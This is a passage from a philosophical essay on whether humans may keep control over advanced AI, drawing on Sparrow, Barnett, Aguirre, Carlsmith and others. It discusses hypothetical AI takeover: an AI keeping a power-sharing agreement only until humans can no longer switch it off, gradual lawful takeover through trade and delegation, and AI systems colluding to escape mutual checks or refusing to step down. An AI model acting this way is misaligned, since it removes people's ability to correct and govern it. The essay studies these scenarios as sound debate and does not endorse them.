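Humans could keep power as well as resources if they and AI systems governed different places. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that humans could have full control of the solar system and a large share of other resources, while AI systems decide what happens in the rest of the universe. Most people don't especially care about distant galaxies, which nobody could reach for a very long time. The participant who guessed at ordinary people's preferences thought that a trillionth of all resources would easily be enough to let every human live as long as they liked and to keep human civilisation going. He was also sympathetic to giving humans a millionth or a thousandth.

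A thousandth of the universe could still support more digital minds than there have ever been humans, so that share still matters on the total view. An AI system that cared only about total well-being would have a reason to agree to the division while humans could still switch it off, then break the agreement once they no longer could. The proposal therefore needs AI systems that keep their promises even when breaking them would do more good.

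If AI systems did keep the agreement, it would satisfy people who care only about who governs on Earth, perhaps including Ruth. But some preferences would remain frustrated wherever people drew the border:

- *No AI system should be able to overrule humans.* A civilisation with the resources of a galaxy could presumably seize the solar system whenever it wanted, so humans would govern themselves only as long as their neighbours allowed it.
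- *Humans should decide how the future as a whole goes.* If this is what Walter wants, offering him the solar system is like promising Prude that nobody will read the book in his own house.
- *Humanity should be the leading civilisation.* Two civilisations can share a galaxy, but they can't both lead it.
- *Certain things should never happen anywhere.* Bentham's Bulldog accepts that people would object to giant torture chambers in distant space, and perhaps to vast populations whose lives are barely worth living.

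A treaty could ban the torture chambers. But each further ban would give humans more control over what happens on the AI side of the border, and with enough bans the agreement would look more like human rule over all of space than a division of it. Humans would also need a way to detect violations in places that might take them thousands of years to reach.

These preferences still count, but they may be weaker than the wish for human government at home. Pollsters could ask people how many years of life they would give up for human rule over the solar system, and how many more for human rule everywhere else. If Ruth would give up two years for the solar system and an afternoon for the rest, a division that left humans the solar system would satisfy nearly all of her preference. If most people are like her, the strongest objection to the laboratory's plan is that it includes Earth. The laboratory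 could offer to leave Earth out, but it would have to do so before switching on the agents, because humans could not enforce the offer afterwards.

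## Consent and self-rule as alternatives to counting preferences

A refusal may count differently from a preference. Suppose a surgeon offers to remove Irene's infected appendix. Irene is a competent adult and knows she will probably die without the operation, but she refuses because the only free slot is on the thirteenth. Her husband, her children and the surgeon all badly want her to go ahead, and their wishes together are stronger than hers. The surgeon still isn't allowed to operate. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, doctors in England and Wales can't treat an adult as unable to decide merely because her decision is unwise.

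The force of Irene's refusal doesn't depend on how strongly she feels or how many people disagree with her, so her family's preferences can't outweigh it, as they could if it were only a preference. Only she can cancel it, by changing her mind. It also covers only her own treatment. If she tried to refuse an operation on behalf of the stranger in the next bed, the surgeon could ignore her, however strongly she felt.

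People who refuse something also don't have to prove how much they care. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, follow Rawls in arguing that a state shouldn't weigh its citizens' claims by the intensity of their desires. To decide between one person's wish for a nature reserve and another's equally strong wish for a golf course, officials would have to take a controversial view of which wishes matter more and pry into people's inner lives. Asking how many years Ruth would give up for human rule pries in the same way, whereas the surgeon doesn't need to ask Irene anything similar.

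If humanity's refusal of AI rule is like Irene's, the laboratory would wrong people by overriding their authority over their own affairs. It wouldn't matter whether their preference about control was worth seven lives per person or a twelfth of one, or whether anyone could justify that preference.

### A patient's refusal and an incumbent's

Not every refusal is binding. In a 1959 referendum, two-thirds of the Swiss men who voted refused to let women vote in federal elections. The men were deciding whether to share power over people who already lived under Swiss law, and they had no right to keep that power to themselves. A successionist could say the same of humans who refuse AI rule.

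Whether people who refuse AI rule are more like Irene or the Swiss men depends on what they are refusing. If they say "AI systems shall not govern us", they are talking about power over humans, as Irene was talking about her own body. They sound more like the Swiss men if they say "AI systems shall never govern anyone, themselves included", at least once there are AI systems with an interest in the matter. The laboratory's agents would govern humans, so people can refuse them without claiming a right to govern anybody else. Walter's wish that humans direct the whole future goes further, and the comparison with Irene doesn't support that further part.

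The surgeon knows more about appendicitis than Irene does, and the agents might know more about government than any human. But inferring a right to rule from superior knowledge is what the philosopher David Estlund calls the "expert/boss fallacy," cited in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026). Rost also discusses a theory more favorable to the laboratory. According to Joseph Raz, an authority is legitimate if following its directives helps people do what they already have reason to do. They needn't understand its reasoning as long as they can judge its track record. On this theory good rulers may not need consent, so a government could be legitimate even though few people have ever consented to the one they live under.

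Rost notes that Raz limited this to cases in which people can judge the authority's performance for themselves. Ruth could tell whether an AI government kept the trains running, but would find it much harder to tell whether it had chosen the right energy policy for the next two centuries.

### Living under a kind master

The philosopher Robert Sparrow's objection to AI rule doesn't depend on whether anyone refuses it. In 1970, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarked that humans might survive only if computers allowed it, and that the computers might keep them as pets if they were lucky. Many people who worry about this have since tried to work out how to make the computers kind. Sparrow replies that humans would still be pets even if the computers were kind.

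His argument uses Pettit's republican theory of freedom, on which people are unfree if someone can interfere with them without having to consider their interests and opinions. A dog's owner therefore dominates it even if he lets it roam the house, because he can shut the door whenever he likes.

Sparrow thinks people would not be free under AI systems that interfered only for their good, or only after asking them what they want. A democratic government should also listen to its citizens, but they can contest its decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow it. Humans couldn't overthrow a superintelligence, so they would depend on its continuing to want to treat them well. Sparrow thinks that even if its makers ensured it would always want to treat people well, they would remain unfree as long as it could harm them if it wanted to. A system incapable of acting against human interests might leave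 them free, but he doubts anyone could build one.

The argument therefore applies even to AI systems that could take control but never do. If the power to take over is what matters, rather than a takeover itself, the laboratory's reason to stop doesn't depend on how much it raises the probability of a takeover. It has the full reason as soon as its agents are strong enough to take over. If they are that strong on the day the laboratory switches them on, Walter will spend his last years at their mercy and will have a complaint about his own life. The three in ten who welcome the agents will have the same complaint, because people can be dominated by agents they welcome, just as a dog is dominated by an owner it adores.

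Many philosophers reject this idea of freedom. *Digital Domination* (2025), which defends it, cites critics such as Ian Carter, who prefer to define freedom as the absence of interference. They can say that a power that will almost certainly never interfere takes away almost no freedom. If the chance that the agents will ever overrule Ruth is one in a million, she can still do practically everything she could do before.

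Republicans answer that power affects people even when nobody uses it. An employee whose boss could sack her on a whim may watch what she says for years, even if he never sacks anyone. By Pettit's test, people are free if they can look one another in the eye without fear or deference, and Sparrow expects humans to pander to a superintelligence as pets do to their owners. This is a good reply if people are anxious. If they trusted the agents completely and had good grounds to, it is less clear what they would have lost, apart from the status of not being at anyone's mercy, and people disagree about how much that status is worth.

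When a human institution dominates people, republicans usually recommend reforming it by replacing its officials or narrowing its mandate. Rost points out that such reforms can't remove power that comes from the difference in ability itself. Parliament could pass a law entitling it to overrule the agents, but the law would achieve nothing if parliament couldn't enforce it. Rost suggests using several AI systems that check one another. Humans would then depend on the systems not joining forces.

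Rost argues that the standards behind this result don't condemn every powerful institution, because they give varied results for existing ones. Central banks, for example, largely satisfy the standard for accountability. This is Rost's reply to the objection that the result comes from judging something defined as cleverer than every human by standards designed for humans. But the reply doesn't show that a benign ruler must be contestable, which is what Sparrow's critics dispute.

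People might not be free under AI rule even if they voted for it. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that legitimate authority depends on conditional authorisation among relative equals. If a superintelligent agent shaped political decisions, the authorisation would become unconditional, because nobody would seem qualified to resist its judgement. A referendum could therefore give the laboratory permission and still end self-rule, just as someone who agrees to become a slave loses her freedom.

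| Situation | Frustrates the control preference? | Overrides a refusal? | Dominates people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents seize power against most people's wishes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The laboratory defies the public, but its agents never use their power to take over | Only for people who mind the power itself | Yes | Yes |
| Voters approve permanent AI rule | Only the minority's | Only the minority's | Yes |
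| Voters approve AI rule that they could really end | Only the minority's | Only the minority's | No |
| AI rulers raise children to love AI rule | Not the children's | Not the children's | Yes |

Unlike counting preferences, Sparrow's argument gives a reason to object to AI rule even if everyone has grown up loving it, because contented people can still be at someone's mercy.

### Takeover through law and trade

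Barnett thinks it would be wrong for AI systems to seize power through violence or lawbreaking, against the wishes of human society. He has far fewer objections to AI systems that gradually acquire legal rights, trade with humans and get hired to run things. He thinks such a peaceful transfer would probably be good, or at least neutral. He has compared humans to eighteenth-century aristocrats, who could have tried to preserve their rank by blocking the industrial revolution. But many of them probably gained from it as individuals, and some became industrialists.

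Barnett describes the peaceful transfer as one that humans make willingly, but a transfer can be lawful and peaceful even if most people oppose it. Suppose that 100 firms employ everyone in a country. A firm that hands its decisions to AI systems gains 3 units for its own staff, but it also weakens human self-government a little, so the staff of every firm, including its own, lose 0.1 units. Whatever the other firms do, each firm's staff are better off by 2.9 units if it hands over its decisions. Once all 100 have done so, the staff of each firm have gained 3 units and lost 10, so everyone would prefer that the transfer hadn't happened, even though nobody used force or broke a law.

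Anthony Aguirre expects competition to work in much this way. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), he argues that executives, military commanders and political parties will cede control to AI systems because refusing would put them at too great a disadvantage. The systems will repeatedly give good advice, until the human in charge does little more than click to approve it. Rost describes a similar process in legislatures. A parliament sees an AI system do well in one field and lawfully gives it control of others, approving each delegation democratically but never voting on the total power it has handed over.

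Lazar made a related point in *Lecture II* (2024), arguing that one person's consent to an online platform's authority does little to justify the harm the platform does to people who don't consent. He also thought that groups should be able to shape the shared terms of their lives, and not just live with the effects of other people's separate choices. If he is right, many individuals' gains from dealing with AI systems wouldn't show that the public had agreed to be governed by them.

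The comparison with aristocrats has another weakness. Aristocrats ruled people who were entitled to a share of power, and a duke who lost his privileges could still become an equal citizen, whereas humans who lost decisive power to AI systems might be left with no comparable status.

A commenter asked Barnett about AI systems that lawfully buy up farmland until large numbers of people can't provide for themselves. Barnett agreed that it would be bad if many people became destitute and died, but he thought this unlikely because automation would create enough wealth to support everyone through dividends, welfare, gifts and the jobs that customers still wanted humans to do. His reply doesn't address the objection that people could be well provided for and still have no say in how they are governed.

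Barnett could reply that people who object should change the law. If seven in ten voters oppose building agents that could take over, their legislature can ban such agents, and a laboratory that builds them anyway will be breaking the law. His emphasis on legality therefore gives the public a way to refuse. But one country's ban doesn't bind a laboratory in another. A ban also won't help much if people decide on it only after the agents own most of the economy and run the courts, because people would then struggle to enforce it.

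### Losing control too early

Joe Carlsmith offers a reason for humans to keep control for now that doesn't require them to be entitled to it. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), he warns against the permanent and unintentional disempowerment of humanity, but says his point isn't that humans have "some deep right to power over AI systems we build". He allows that sharing power with AI agents, especially conscious and cooperative ones, might turn out to be the right path, and that sophisticated systems might have just claims to political rights. He wants humans to choose that path deliberately and with full knowledge, rather than lose control before they are mature enough to understand what is at stake.

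If a fifteen-year-old inherits a large estate, her guardians won't let her sign it away, even though she may be right to give most of it to charity one day and her tenants may already have a claim to some of it. Similarly, Carlsmith's position would count against creating the agents even if the polls reversed and seven in ten people were eager to be governed by them, because those people may not understand what they are giving up.

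Carlsmith's position supports a permanent refusal less strongly than Irene's case does. Irene may keep refusing for as long as she likes, no matter how well she understands appendicitis. If humans fully understood the choice and still wouldn't share power with AI systems that had a just claim to it, his reason for keeping control would no longer apply.

Nobody can say when humanity will be ready to share power, whereas an heir comes of age on a known date. Colonial governments told their subjects that they weren't ready for self-government and, having an interest in continuing to rule, seldom decided that they were. Humans might be just as slow to declare themselves ready, while people who need the medicines die. Still, some kinds of ignorance are easy to recognise. Carlsmith observes that we have very little idea how to identify which artificial systems warrant moral concern, and as long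 as that is true, nobody can claim to be handing over power with full knowledge.

### Who has to agree

Irene decides for herself, but no single person can decide who governs humanity. If everyone had a veto, one objector among 8.2 billion people could stop the agents or block any other decision about shared government. Voting avoids this, but the result may depend on how the votes are grouped. Suppose nine countries with 10 million voters each oppose AI rule by 90 per cent to 10, and a tenth country with 200 million voters favours it by 70 per cent to 30. In a combined count, AI rule wins by 149 million votes to 141 million, although nine of the ten countries voted against it.

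No such vote is expected. Aguirre calls it deeply wrong that nearly all of humanity is left out of the discussion. He also points out that if humanity loses control, so does every national government, including those of the United States and China. Citizens of countries without an AI industry would therefore lose their governments because of a decision those governments had no part in.

The three in ten who want the agents can complain that the majority is deciding for them too. Their claim differs from Irene's, because a right to refuse treatment isn't a right to receive any treatment one wants, especially one the surgeon would have to give to everyone on the ward. But since the majority has refused AI rulers and not medicines, the minority can fairly demand that governments use more limited AI systems to look for the medicines, and let people take advice from AI in their own affairs.

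Voters accept defeat partly because they may win next time. If a vote permanently transferred power to AI, the people who opposed AI rule would lose that chance. A higher threshold would help only somewhat, because even if 95 per cent of people approved, more than 400 million would live under rulers they had refused. Those people would have a much weaker complaint if the public could still end AI rule later.

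People who haven't been born can't vote. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson suggested to James Madison that every constitution should lapse after nineteen years, because he calculated that most of the adults who adopted it would be dead by then. Later generations could repeal a ban on creating AI capable of taking over, but not an irrevocable transfer of power to it.

That is a reason to wait, but not a reason to stop later generations from ever changing their minds. According to *1-page outline of Carlsmith's otherness and control series*, Carlsmith feels some discomfort about trying to control the values of future humans. Schools that taught every child to despise AI systems would preserve human rule in the same way that AI rulers could preserve theirs by teaching children to love AI rule.

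Voters could also limit AI rule to nineteen years. The limit would work only if the AI agents stepped down when they could have stayed in power, and on Sparrow's view, people who had to rely on the agents to do that would already be unfree.

### Self-rule for AI agents

AI agents might demand self-rule as well. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that an AI system could be a person in the political sense without feeling anything. On Rawls's account, full members of society are those with the capacities to have a sense of justice and to form and pursue a conception of the good. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't think current systems have these capacities, or that later ones will unless developers deliberately build them in. But a system that had both could make valid claims on the state. A vote by the seven in ten couldn't cancel those claims, just as a vote by the Swiss men couldn't cancel women's.

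Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't conclude that AI persons should have exactly the same rights as humans. An AI person could split into copies, merge them again or restore an earlier version of itself, so it is unclear how many votes it should have. Rawls also assumed that people's abilities are similar enough that no one can dominate the rest, which might no longer be true. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask whether humans and AI persons would live under one constitution or as two peoples, with something like international law between them. Two peoples could each govern themselves, and a refusal modelled on Irene's requires nothing more. But international law has often given weak countries little protection from strong ones.

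Humans can dominate AI persons too. If the most powerful AI systems were persons, the off switch that most American voters seem to want would give humans the same arbitrary power over those systems that Sparrow doesn't want AI systems to have over humans. But without the switch, humans might be at the mercy of those systems.

*Consider granting AIs freedom* proposes a compromise in which AI systems own their labour but remain under some controls and don't receive every legal right they ask for. Their own income would make them less dependent on human goodwill. But if they became rich enough, they could use their wealth to achieve the kind of lawful takeover that most people would oppose.

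Howells-Whitaker and Lazar report that a dozen US states have considered bills to deny AI systems legal personhood. They also cite the *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, whose supporters want to deny AI systems this status and to stop developers from designing systems that would deserve it. If Howells-Whitaker and Lazar are right, an AI person would still have a claim even if the law denied it legal personhood. A law against building AI persons would wrong no AI person, and it would let humans govern themselves without ruling over anyone else.
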